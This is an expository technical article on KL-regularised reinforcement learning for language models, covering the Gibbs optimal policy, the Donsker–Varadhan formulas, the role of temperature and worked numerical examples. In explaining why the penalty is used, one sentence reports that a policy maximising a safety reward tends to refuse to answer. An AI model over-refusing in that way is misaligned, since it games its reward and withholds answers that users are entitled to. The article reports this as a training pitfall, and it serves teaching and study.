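# KL-regularised objectives in reinforcement learning: the Donsker–Varadhan representation, temperature and reference policy

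## What is a KL-regularised objective?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from numerical scores for what it does. A program with a KL-regularised objective is trained to maximise its average score minus a penalty that grows as its behaviour moves away from some reference behaviour. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The best-known use of the objective is in training large language models, where the reference is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning began.

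The idea came from control theory in the 2000s, where *Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* penalised the KL divergence between a system's controlled and uncontrolled dynamics. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied the penalty to neural networks that generate melodies and molecules. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied it to a language model that learned from human judgements.

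### Policies, rewards and references

A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives each available action a probability in a given situation. A language model is usually treated as a policy by taking its input as the situation and its output as the action, as in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026). The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying those probabilities along a response y to a prompt x gives π(y|x), the probability of the whole response. Jaques and colleagues treat each note of a melody as a separate action. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) treats the whole response as one action, which is simpler and enough for the definitions.

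The *reward* r(x, y) is a number that scores response y to prompt x. Since the policy is random, we aim to improve the *expected reward* E_π[r], which is the sum of each response's reward weighted by the probability that the policy produces it, averaged over prompts. For a single prompt, we can omit x from the notation.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a toy example small enough to work by hand. It has five possible responses, three correct (reward 1) and two wrong (reward 0). The model initially assigns probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18 to the correct responses and 0.25 to each wrong one, so its expected reward is 0.5.

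The *reference policy*, π_ref, is the fixed or slowly changing policy from which the objective measures divergence. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026), it is the model straight after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) notes that the reference policy is often the base model, though it need not be.

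### Measuring the distance

For two distributions p and q over the same outcomes, the KL divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ).

The KL divergence of p from q is the average, weighted by p's probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio between each outcome's probability under p and its probability under q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Individual outcomes can contribute negative terms, but the total is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are identical.

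KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. For example, the divergence of a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time from a fair coin is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. The divergence of the fair coin from the biased one is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats.

KL(π‖π_ref), with the trained policy first, is called the *reverse* KL and averages over responses from the trained policy, while KL(π_ref‖π) is called the *forward* KL and averages over responses from the reference. The penalty is normally the reverse KL, which is convenient because it can be estimated from the responses that training already draws from π.

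The two directions of the KL divergence differ most when one policy gives zero probability to an action that the other might take. If the policy is a two-headed coin and the reference is a fair one, the reverse KL is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. Swapping the coins makes it infinite, because tails then has probability one half under the policy and zero under the reference, so the ratio inside the logarithm is infinite. The *support* of a policy is the set of actions to which it gives positive probability. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) state in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* that if a policy gives any probability to an action outside the reference's support, its objective is minus infinity, so no reward can compensate, however large.

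For language models, the divergence is usually finite. As Dymetman points out, a standard model that generates text token by token gives every response some positive probability, and *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) assumes full support. But the probability can be tiny. If the reference produces a certain response once in a million tries, a policy that always produces it has a divergence of log(1,000,000), about 13.8 nats.

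### The objective

Putting the pieces together, the objective is

J(π) = E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

The expected reward favours responses that score well, while the KL term subtracts a penalty for any departure from the reference policy, whether or not the departure is beneficial. The coefficient β > 0, called the *temperature*, sets the size of this penalty in units of reward per nat of KL divergence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes it as setting how much reward is needed to justify a given departure. At β = 0.1, the penalty for always giving a response that the reference gives one time in a million is about 1.4 units of reward, so doing this is better than staying at the reference only if it raises the expected reward by more than 1.4.

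Dymetman's five-response example illustrates the trade-off with three policies: the reference itself, a policy that always gives the first correct answer, and a policy that gives only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the reference (0.20, 0.44 and 0.36).

| Policy | Expected reward | KL from reference | J at β = 0.1 | J at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
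| Always the first correct answer | 1 | 2.30 | 0.77 | −1.30 |
| Correct answers in the reference's proportions | 1 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.31 |

With the cheap penalty, both of the always-correct policies beat the reference. With the expensive one, neither does. At either price, the policy that spreads its answers beats the one that repeats itself, although their expected rewards are equal. (The true optimum is none of the three: it reweights each response in the reference by exp(reward/β), so wrong answers become rarer but never vanish.)

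The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, because doubling both β and every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Ziegler and colleagues therefore rescaled their learned reward to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's responses.

Ziegler and colleagues also include the penalty in the reward, giving each response y the modified reward r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The average of this reward under π is J(π), so maximising J is ordinary reward maximisation, except that the reward depends on the policy being trained.

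Many papers use the *inverse temperature*, η = 1/β, but notation varies. Ji and colleagues use η in this sense, so a larger η means a weaker penalty, while Xiong and colleagues use η for the penalty coefficient itself. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, write the inverse temperature as β and minimise costs rather than maximise rewards. With β as the penalty coefficient, the notations translate as follows.

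| Work | What it writes for β | What it writes for π_ref |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | 1/η | π^ref |
| Xiong and colleagues | η | π₀ |
| Fox and colleagues | 1/β | ρ |
| Jaques and colleagues | c | p |
| Ziegler and colleagues | β | ρ |
| *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* | λ (η is the learning rate) | π_θref |
| *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* | γ | π_ref |

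### A uniform reference gives an entropy bonus

Reinforcement learning has an older device that looks different: a bonus for acting randomly. It is a special case of the KL penalty, as Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, works out. Let the reference give each of k actions the same probability, 1/k. Then

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log π(y) + log k = log k − H(π),

where H(π) = −Σ_y π(y) log π(y) is the *entropy* of the policy. Entropy is zero when the policy always does the same thing, and reaches its maximum, log k, when the policy chooses uniformly. The objective becomes E_π[r] + βH(π) − β log k. The last term is the same for every policy, so maximising J amounts to maximising reward plus β times entropy, the standard objective of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Fox and colleagues use a uniform reference in their examples, to represent having no prior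 knowledge about which actions are good.

For a language model that would be a poor choice, because picking tokens uniformly at random produces gibberish. With a general reference, the penalty splits in two:

−KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π) + E_π[log π_ref].

The objective still includes an entropy bonus, but it also rewards responses that are likely under the reference policy. The entropy bonus makes the optimal policy random. Jaques and colleagues also considered adding only log π_ref to the task reward, without the entropy bonus. The optimal policy is then deterministic and always chooses the single action with the highest long-run value.

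### Why penalise divergence at all?

Most of the examples come from two kinds of language-model training. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare responses, and a separate reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher under the reward model. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a checker marks each answer right or wrong, and the mark is the reward. Developers use RLVR mainly to improve a model's reasoning.

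The literature usually gives three reasons for the penalty, and they are separate enough that one could hold where another fails.

One reason for the KL penalty is that rewards are unreliable far from familiar behaviour. A reward model learns from a limited set of responses, so its scores may not be sensible for text unlike any of them. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, include the penalty partly to keep their model's summaries close to those the reward model was trained on, and Ziegler and colleagues had already given much the same reason. Even when a reward accurately measures what it is meant to, unwanted behaviour can maximise it. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a safety reward, for which the highest-scoring policy tends to refuse to answer. Unfamiliar responses should be less of a problem in RLVR, since a checker that compares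 a final answer with a known solution does not depend on having seen similar responses.

The penalty also preserves abilities that the reference has but the reward doesn't cover. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge continuations of a passage only for style, such as how positive or vividly descriptive they were, and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. In the melody experiments of Jaques and colleagues, the reward covered some rules of music theory, and a network trained on existing melodies supplied the rest. Listeners rated the results as more pleasing than that network's own output. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) reports that training without any constraint often ends in incoherent or meaningless text. But it also criticises the penalty, because a fixed reference restrains good changes to the policy as well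 as bad ones, and can make the best policy unreachable.

The remaining reason for the KL term is mathematical and would apply even to a flawless reward. Expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, so when several responses tie for the best score, any mixture of them is optimal. In Dymetman's toy case, infinitely many policies give only the three correct answers, and all of them have expected reward 1. If one response is strictly best, the only optimal policy puts all its probability on that response. Korbak and colleagues stress that neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent this, and that nobody would want a language model that produced only one sentence, even if that sentence were the best. Reverse KL is strictly convex in π, so subtracting it makes the objective strictly concave, which means it has at most one maximum. The policy at that maximum keeps the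 reference policy's relative probabilities among equally good responses.

That guarantee holds only for β > 0, and some developers now set β to zero. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* lists four works from 2025 that report better performance without the KL term. Dymetman cites others who consider the penalty needlessly conservative for models that reason at length before answering.

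## What is the Donsker–Varadhan representation, and what does it say about the best policy?

For any β > 0, the policy that maximises J has an exact formula: take the reference's probability for each response, multiply it by exp(reward/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. The proof takes a few lines. It rests on a link between KL divergence and averages of exponentials, which probability theorists write as a pair of mirror-image formulas. Let f be a function that gives each response a number, and let E_ref denote the average over responses drawn from the reference. Then

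log E_ref[e^f] = sup over π of { E_π[f] − KL(π‖π_ref) }

and

KL(π‖π_ref) = sup over f of { E_π[f] − log E_ref[e^f] }.

Here sup is the supremum, the smallest number that the expression in braces never exceeds. It is the maximum when some policy or function attains it.

The first formula fixes f and maximises over policies. With f = r/β, the expression in braces is J(π)/β, so the left-hand side gives the best attainable value of J(π)/β without a search over policies. The second formula fixes the policy and maximises over functions, which gives the KL divergence.

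### Names and origins

People use the name Donsker–Varadhan for both formulas. In *The Gibbs variational principle and the Donsker-Varadhan lemma*, Rodríguez Gálvez calls the first the Gibbs variational principle and the second the Donsker–Varadhan lemma. Gangwani, Peng and Zhou (2020) also use "Donsker–Varadhan representation" for the second in *Harnessing Distribution Ratio Estimators for Learning Agents with Quality and Diversity*. But Alquier (2021) names the first after Donsker and Varadhan in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, and *Information from coincidences* (2026) lists both the Gibbs and Donsker–Varadhan names for it.

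Sources also credit the formulas differently. Rodríguez Gálvez traces the first formula to a theorem in J. W. Gibbs's 1902 book on statistical mechanics and the second to a 1975 paper by M. D. Donsker and S. R. S. Varadhan. *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds* (2023) also cites the 1975 paper, while *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) cites one from 1983. According to Alquier, the finite case of the first formula has been known since Kullback, and the general case is due to Donsker and Varadhan.

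Gibbs considered a physical system at a fixed temperature, where the probability of each state is proportional to exp(−energy/temperature). Of all distributions over states, this one has the lowest *free energy*, which is average energy minus temperature times entropy. In reinforcement learning, if we treat reward as negative energy and KL divergence as negative entropy, maximising J is the same as minimising free energy. The terms "temperature" and "Gibbs policy" come from this correspondence.

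Donsker and Varadhan worked on *large deviations*, the theory of how quickly the probabilities of rare events shrink. A special choice of f shows the connection. Let A be a set of responses, and let f be 0 on A and minus infinity everywhere else. Then e^f is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere, so E_ref[e^f] is the probability π_ref(A). On the right-hand side, any policy that ever leaves A scores minus infinity. What remains is

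log π_ref(A) = −min { KL(π‖π_ref) : π always stays in A }.

So the less likely an event is under the reference, the larger the KL divergence needed to make it certain. *Information from coincidences* identifies this as the basic step behind the standard large-deviation bounds for rare patterns. In Dymetman's five-response example, no always-correct policy has a smaller KL divergence from the reference than the one that keeps the reference's proportions among the correct responses. The same reasoning shows that the chance of a fair coin landing heads at least 90 per cent of the time in n flips shrinks roughly like exp(−0.37n), where 0.37 is the KL divergence of a 90-per-cent-heads coin from the fair one.

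Richemond and Maginnis (2017), in *A Short Variational Proof of Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q*, applied the first formula to reinforcement learning, to explain why two families of algorithms that look quite different arrive at the same result. (Readers who check their derivation should know that two of the displayed equations lack a factor of the temperature in front of the logarithm. Their final expression for the optimal value has it.)

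### One identity proves both

Let Z = E_ref[exp(r/β)], and suppose for now that it is finite. The *Gibbs policy* is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Physicists call Z the partition function, and log Z is the *log-partition*.

Start by taking logarithms of this definition and solving for the reward:

r(y) = β log Z + β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ).

Now average both sides over responses from an arbitrary policy π, and subtract β KL(π‖π_ref), which is β times the average of log(π/π_ref). The π_ref terms cancel, leaving

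E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The left-hand side is J(π), and only the last term on the right depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are identical, so J(π) is at most β log Z, and only π = π* reaches that value. Dividing by β and writing f for r/β gives the Gibbs variational principle.

The second formula comes from rearranging the same identity. With β = 1 and f in place of r, and with π_f for the Gibbs policy that f produces, it becomes

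KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[f] − log E_ref[e^f] + KL(π‖π_f).

The last term is never negative, so the rest cannot exceed KL(π‖π_ref) for any f. The two are equal when π_f = π, which happens when f is log(π/π_ref) plus any constant.

If π never gives some response that the reference does give, the ideal f is minus infinity on that response. Finite functions can still bring the expression as close to the divergence as we like. Donsker and Varadhan's original proof shows this by clipping the ratio π/π_ref to lie between 1/n and n and letting n grow. If instead π gives a response outside the reference's support, raising f without limit on that response sends the expression to infinity, and the divergence is also infinite.

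This proof uses no calculus or constrained optimisation. As Dymetman stresses, the only fact it needs about KL divergence is that it is non-negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Rodríguez Gálvez also links the formulas through convex duality. For a fixed reference, KL divergence is a convex function of π, and its convex conjugate is log E_ref[e^f]. Taking the conjugate of a well-behaved convex function twice returns the original function, so each formula implies the other.

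### What the identity gives

The unique best policy is π*, and its value is β log Z. Any other policy π falls short of that value by exactly β KL(π‖π*). Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, states the result in this form for training language-model agents and calls the solution "classical".

Maximising J is the same as minimising the reverse KL divergence from π*, so a KL-regularised objective implicitly defines a specific target distribution. If a neural network can't represent π* exactly, the best policy it can represent is the one with the smallest reverse KL from π*. The identity also lets us bound a policy's divergence from π* by how far its value falls short of the best possible. For example, at β = 0.1, a policy whose value is within 0.01 of the best possible is at most 0.1 nats from π*.

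Putting π = π_ref into the identity gives another expression for the best value. The reference pays no penalty, so J(π_ref) is just its expected reward, and

β log Z = E_ref[r] + β KL(π_ref‖π*).

Optimisation can therefore increase the objective by at most β times the forward KL between the reference and the Gibbs policy. If every response has the same reward, π* equals π_ref and the gain is zero.

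For a language model, the catch is Z. It is an average over every possible response, and the responses that contribute most may be ones that the reference hardly ever produces. Zhang gets around this by working with the logarithm of the Gibbs formula,

β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) = r(y) − β log Z,

which has to hold for every response y. The unknown β log Z is the same for all responses to a given prompt, so Zhang treats it as the intercept in a regression and fits the equation by least squares on sampled responses. The reference in this method is the copy of the model that generated the samples. For a policy π that is still in training, the best-fitting intercept is E_ref[r] + β KL(π_ref‖π), which matches the formula for the best value except that the current policy stands in for the unknown π*.

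### A worked example

Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1.

| Response | Reference | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Reference × exp(reward/β) | Gibbs policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.279 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.379 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.739 | 0.343 |

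The fifth column sums to Z ≈ 2.154, and dividing each entry by Z gives the last column. The best value is log 2.154, or about 0.768. C has the highest reward, but B is the most likely response under π* because the reference policy produces B three times as often as C, and the reward difference is slightly too small to offset this.

Comparing π* with some other policies shows the shortfall at work.

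| Policy | Expected reward | KL from reference | J | KL from π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbs policy | 1.06 | 0.297 | 0.768 | 0 |
| Each response one third of the time | 1.00 | 0.241 | 0.759 | 0.008 |
| Reference | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.268 |
| Always B | 1.00 | 1.204 | −0.204 | 0.971 |
| Always C | 2.00 | 2.303 | −0.303 | 1.070 |

In every row, the last two columns sum to 0.768 (apart from rounding), as the identity requires when β = 1. The policy that always gives C has nearly twice the expected reward of π*, but its objective value is the lowest of the five, and lower than with no training. The uniform policy is almost as good as π*. The objective is quite flat near the optimum, so a policy can differ somewhat from π* and still have only a small shortfall.

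### The ratio rule

Dividing the Gibbs formula for one response by the formula for another cancels Z. In logarithms,

log( π*(a) / π*(b) ) = log( π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β.

Under the best policy, the log-odds of a against b equal the reference log-odds plus the reward difference divided by β. In the example, C is one sixth as likely as A under the reference policy. C's reward is higher by 2, which multiplies the odds by e² ≈ 7.39, so C is about 1.23 times as likely as A under the best policy.

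This is why responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the reference policy. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the best policy, because only differences between rewards affect it. The odds between a and b also do not depend on which other responses are available or how they score.

Conversely, π*, π_ref and β determine every reward difference, but not the rewards themselves, because the constant cancels. Direct preference optimisation, which trains language models on people's preferences without a separate reward model, uses this form of the optimal policy, as Dymetman notes.

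### When is there a best policy?

These results require E_ref[exp(r/β)] to be finite. According to Dymetman, this holds whenever there are finitely many responses or the reward has an upper limit. It also holds in Zhang's setting, which assumes a finite vocabulary, responses of bounded length and a bounded reward.

A simple case shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose that rewards under the reference follow an exponential distribution with mean m, so that the chance of a reward above t is exp(−t/m). Then E_ref[exp(r/β)] is finite only if β is greater than m. Now take the policy that behaves like the reference but gives only responses with a reward above t. Its expected reward is t + m and its divergence from the reference is t/m, so

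J = m + t(1 − β/m).

If β is less than m, this grows without limit as t increases. Whatever value a policy reaches, a more selective policy reaches a higher one, so there is no best policy. If the reward's upper tail is heavier than exponential, the condition fails at every β, which matters when the reward is an imperfect proxy.

### Bounds, and estimates from samples

Without the suprema, both formulas reduce to the same inequality:

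E_π[f] ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) + log E_ref[e^f].

It holds for every policy and every function, and it limits how different an average can be under π from what the reference would lead us to expect. Richemond and Maginnis use this kind of argument to bound how much expected reward a policy loses by differing from the optimal one. For rewards confined to a range of width B, the bound works out as

E_π*[r] − E_π[r] ≤ B √( KL(π*‖π) / 2 ).

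In the three-response example, the reference earns 0.56 less reward than π*, and the bound allows a gap of up to 0.77. The bound limits only the loss in reward, whereas the shortfall identity gives the exact loss in reward and penalty combined.

The inequality is also the main tool of PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of statistics that bounds how much worse a learned predictor will do on new data than on its training data. Alquier presents a bound that holds, with high probability, for all distributions over predictors at once. Under this bound, the average error on new data is at most the average training error, plus KL/λ, plus terms that do not depend on which distribution the learner picks. The KL divergence is from a distribution fixed before seeing the data, and λ is a positive number that the analyst chooses. Minimising this bound is a KL-regularised problem with temperature 1/λ and training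 error as negative reward, so the solution is a Gibbs distribution. This gives an independent reason for penalising KL, because the penalty accounts for the risk of fitting quirks in a limited sample. The result does not carry over directly to language-model training, where the policy is a distribution over responses rather than over predictors.

For a fixed policy π, any f in the inequality gives a lower bound on the KL divergence from the reference. In the example, the divergence of π* from the reference is 0.297 nats. The bound for π = π* is 0.220 with f = r/2 and 0.016 with f = 2r. It is exact with f = r, because r is the log ratio plus a constant.

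That makes it possible to estimate a divergence from samples alone, which helps when the probabilities can't be calculated. Both averages in E_π[f] − log E_ref[e^f] can be estimated from samples, so a neural network can represent f and be trained to maximise the expression. Gangwani and colleagues wanted a set of policies that all perform a task well but in different ways, such as a robot arm that can insert a peg from several positions. To measure how different two policies are, they needed the ratio between how often each one visits a given situation and takes a given action there. ValueDICE, one of the estimators they studied, trains a function to maximise the Donsker–Varadhan expression, and the trained function gives the log ratio up to a constant.

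For a given f, the estimated divergence is biased upward, because the logarithm of a sample average is, on average, lower than the logarithm of the true average. This method is usually unnecessary for language models, because we can compute the probability of any response under both the policy and the reference.

### The penalty as an adversary

The second formula also lets us interpret the penalty as protection against errors in the reward. Ortega and Lee (2014) worked out this interpretation for single decisions in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, and Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) extended it to sequences of decisions and to other penalties in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*.

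Write f as Δ/β, where Δ(y) is an amount to subtract from the reward of response y. Substituting the second formula for the KL term in J gives

J(π) = inf over Δ of { E_π[r − Δ] + β log E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] },

where inf is the infimum, the counterpart of the supremum for minimisation. Adding a constant to Δ changes the two terms by equal and opposite amounts, so we can choose the constant that makes the logarithm zero. This leaves

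J(π) = inf { E_π[r − Δ] : E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1 }.

The objective now has no KL term and is the expected reward in the worst case, after an imagined adversary has altered the rewards within a limit. Maximising J means choosing a policy before the adversary moves. Because of the exponential, large reductions count heavily towards the limit, particularly for responses that are common under the reference, and the adversary can offset a reduction only by raising the reward of another response.

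The adversary's best move against a given policy π is Δ(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Subtracting Δ lowers the reward of responses that are more likely under the policy than under the reference, and raises the reward of those that are less likely. The resulting reward, r − β log(π/π_ref), is the one Ziegler and colleagues used in training.

At the optimum, Δ(y) = r(y) − β log Z, so every response has the same altered reward, β log Z. In the example, the adversary raises A's reward by 0.768, lowers B's by 0.232 and lowers C's by 1.232, which makes all three equal to 0.768. In game theory this is called an indifference condition, because a player who randomises in equilibrium must have no reason to prefer any of the options being mixed. The condition can also be used to test whether a policy is optimal. For the uniform policy, the altered rewards are 0.588, 0.895 and 0.796, so the policy would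 improve by giving A less often and B more.

Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the sequential case with a grid world where an agent gets 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for each step into water. Next to the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for moving towards the water. A strong penalty makes the agent protect itself against large changes of this kind, but its guaranteed value is lower. When the penalty is weak, the agent behaves almost deterministically and the adversary can change the rewards only a little.

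Under this interpretation, the policy's expected reward is at least J(π) for any altered reward within the budget. Because the exponential is convex, the budget E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1 implies that the average of Δ under the reference is zero or less. The guarantee therefore never covers an error that has inflated the reference's average reward. Suppose that C's true reward in the example is 1 instead of 2, and the other rewards are correct. The Gibbs policy's expected reward is then 0.72, which is below J(π) = 0.768. If A's true reward is also at least 0.34 higher than stated, the combined change fits the budget and the guarantee holds.

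When an error exceeds the budget, the floor drops by β log E_ref[exp(Δ/β)], in this case to 0.61. The floor still gives some protection against a reward that is too generous, but this protection weakens as the overestimates grow. A learned reward model that overrates a few strange responses makes this kind of error.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether a stronger penalty makes a policy more robust. Plots by Eysenbach and Levine (2021), for maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, suggested that it could do the opposite, and that the trained policy was not even robust to the reward it was trained on. Brekelmans and colleagues find that a stronger penalty does make the policy more robust when they measure KL divergence from a uniform reference instead of entropy. The two objectives have the same best policy and differ only by the constant β log k, but this constant affects whether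 the guarantee holds, because the guarantee compares expected reward with the value of the objective. An entropy bonus raises that value above the policy's expected reward, so even the unaltered reward fails to meet the guarantee. The unaltered reward always meets it under a KL penalty, which can only lower the value.

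## How does the temperature control the distance from the reference policy?

In the Gibbs policy, π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, the temperature β appears only as the divisor of the reward. For a given reward and reference policy, changing β therefore moves the best policy along a single curve. Lowering β from infinity to zero moves it from the reference policy to one that produces only the highest-scoring responses.

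### The two ends of the range

If rewards are bounded and β is very large, r(y)/β is close to zero for every response. The factor exp(r(y)/β) is therefore close to 1, and the best policy is close to the reference.

If one response has a lower reward than another by d, the ratio rule shrinks its odds against the other by a factor of exp(−d/β), which goes to zero as β does. Responses that tie for the highest reward keep their relative probabilities. The best policy therefore approaches the reference conditioned on the highest-reward responses, which is the distribution we get by sampling from the reference and discarding every response below the maximum reward. Dymetman calls this limit the filtered model. In the three-response example it always gives C, and in the five-response example it gives correct answers in the reference's proportions.

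By the large-deviation formula in the previous section, the filtered model's KL divergence from the reference is −log π_ref(A), where A is the set of top responses. This is 2.30 nats in the three-response example and 0.69 nats in the five-response one. For any positive β, the best policy is at most this far from the reference. This upper bound exists only if some response attains the maximum score. If longer responses score ever closer to 1 but none reaches it, there are no top responses to condition on, and the divergence grows without limit as β falls.

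Letting β approach zero is different from setting it to zero, because at zero all policies that give only top responses tie. At any positive β, the filtered model scores higher than the others by β times the difference in their divergences. In the five-response example, it leads the policy that always gives the first correct answer by 1.61β, or 0.16 at β = 0.1 and 0.0016 at β = 0.001. In practice, training easily loses a preference this small and often ends with a few top responses instead of the full mixture.

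Dymetman also shows that the convergence holds in only one direction of the KL divergence. The divergence of the filtered model from π* goes to zero, but the divergence of π* from the filtered model is infinite at every positive β, because π* gives lower-scoring responses some probability and the filtered model gives them none. Any language model with full support also has infinite divergence from the filtered model, so reverse KL from the filtered model is useless as a training objective.

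### Reward and divergence rise together

Between the two ends, the algebra is simpler with the inverse temperature η = 1/β. The log-partition is log Z = log E_ref[exp(ηr)], and its derivative is the expected reward of the Gibbs policy:

d log Z / dη = E_ref[r exp(ηr)] / Z = E_π*[r].

Differentiating again gives the variance of the reward under that policy:

dE_π*[r] / dη = E_π*[r²] − (E_π*[r])² = Var_π*(r).

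For the divergence, average log(π*/π_ref) = ηr − log Z over π*, which gives KL(π*‖π_ref) = η E_π*[r] − log Z. When we differentiate this, the two expected-reward terms cancel, leaving

dKL(π*‖π_ref) / dη = η Var_π*(r).

Unless every possible response has the same reward, the variance of the reward is positive, so lowering β always raises both the expected reward and the divergence. Here is the three-response example again, with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

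| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from reference | Variance of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (reference) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 | 0.39 |
| 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.94 | 2.02 | 0.06 |
| Limit at 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 | 0 |

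As η increases, B becomes more likely at first and then less likely. The derivative of log π*(y) with respect to η is r(y) − E_π*[r], so a response gains probability only while its reward is above the policy's current average. B has a reward of 1, and the average passes 1 at β ≈ 1.12, where B's probability peaks at 38 per cent.

Dividing one derivative by the other gives the most useful fact about β:

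dE_π*[r] / dKL = β.

At the optimum, a small increase in divergence allows the expected reward to rise by β times that increase. Between the rows for β = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the expected reward rises by 0.52 and the divergence by 0.76 nats. The ratio, 0.68 units of reward per nat, lies between the two values of β, as it should.

The reward gained per nat of divergence is highest near the reference policy. For small η, the gain in reward is about η Var_ref(r), while the divergence is about η² Var_ref(r)/2. At β = 10, the example gains 0.047 in reward with a divergence of 0.0024 nats, or about 20 units of reward per nat.

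### A penalty and a KL budget give the same policies

Instead of charging for divergence, we could set a limit on it: maximise E_π[r] subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ K. This K is called the *KL budget*. The two problems have the same solutions. To see this, take any policy π whose divergence is no larger than that of π*. Since J(π) cannot exceed J(π*),

E_π[r] ≤ E_π*[r] − β ( KL(π*‖π_ref) − KL(π‖π_ref) ) ≤ E_π*[r].

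The optimal policy π* has the highest expected reward of any policy whose divergence from the reference is no larger than its own. As β falls, this divergence rises continuously from zero to its ceiling, so each divergence budget below the ceiling corresponds to exactly one β. In the example, a budget of 0.30 nats corresponds to β = 1 and a budget of 1.06 nats to β = 0.5. Raising the budget above the ceiling of 2.30 nats does not increase the achievable expected reward.

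*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the same equivalence from convex optimisation, where β is the Lagrange multiplier of the budget constraint. A third version of the problem fixes the expected reward and minimises the divergence. Dymetman proves that the Gibbs policy with that expected reward solves this version too. If we plot the best attainable reward against the divergence, all three versions trace the same curve, called the *frontier*. Its slope at each point is β, and it flattens as the divergence grows.

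With many prompts, the limit on KL divergence can apply to each prompt or to the average over prompts. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) limits the average, and the solution then uses the same β for every prompt. The policy diverges more from the reference on prompts whose responses differ a lot in reward, and not at all on prompts whose responses all score the same. Applying the same limit to each prompt separately would need a different β for each, and could never achieve more reward for the same average divergence.

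### Only reward divided by β matters

Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, so doubling the rewards in the example at β = 1 gives the probabilities in the row for β = 0.5. If the KL budget K is fixed instead of β, rescaling the rewards changes the units of the frontier's reward axis but not which policy is best.

Values of β from different papers are therefore comparable only if the reward scales match. The scale can also drift within a single training run. When Ziegler and colleagues collected human judgements during training, they retrained their reward model 19 times, and normalising its scores kept the meaning of β roughly constant.

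Rewards with the same variance can still give different divergences. At β = 1, a normally distributed reward with variance 1 gives a divergence of 0.5 nats. A right-or-wrong reward rescaled to the same variance gives 1.2 nats if the reference policy is right 10 per cent of the time.

### Adjusting β to hold a target divergence

For a fixed reward and reference policy, β determines the optimal policy's divergence from the reference. But Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different divergences, which made the models hard to compare. The runs must have stopped at different distances from the optimum, or had somewhat different reward models.

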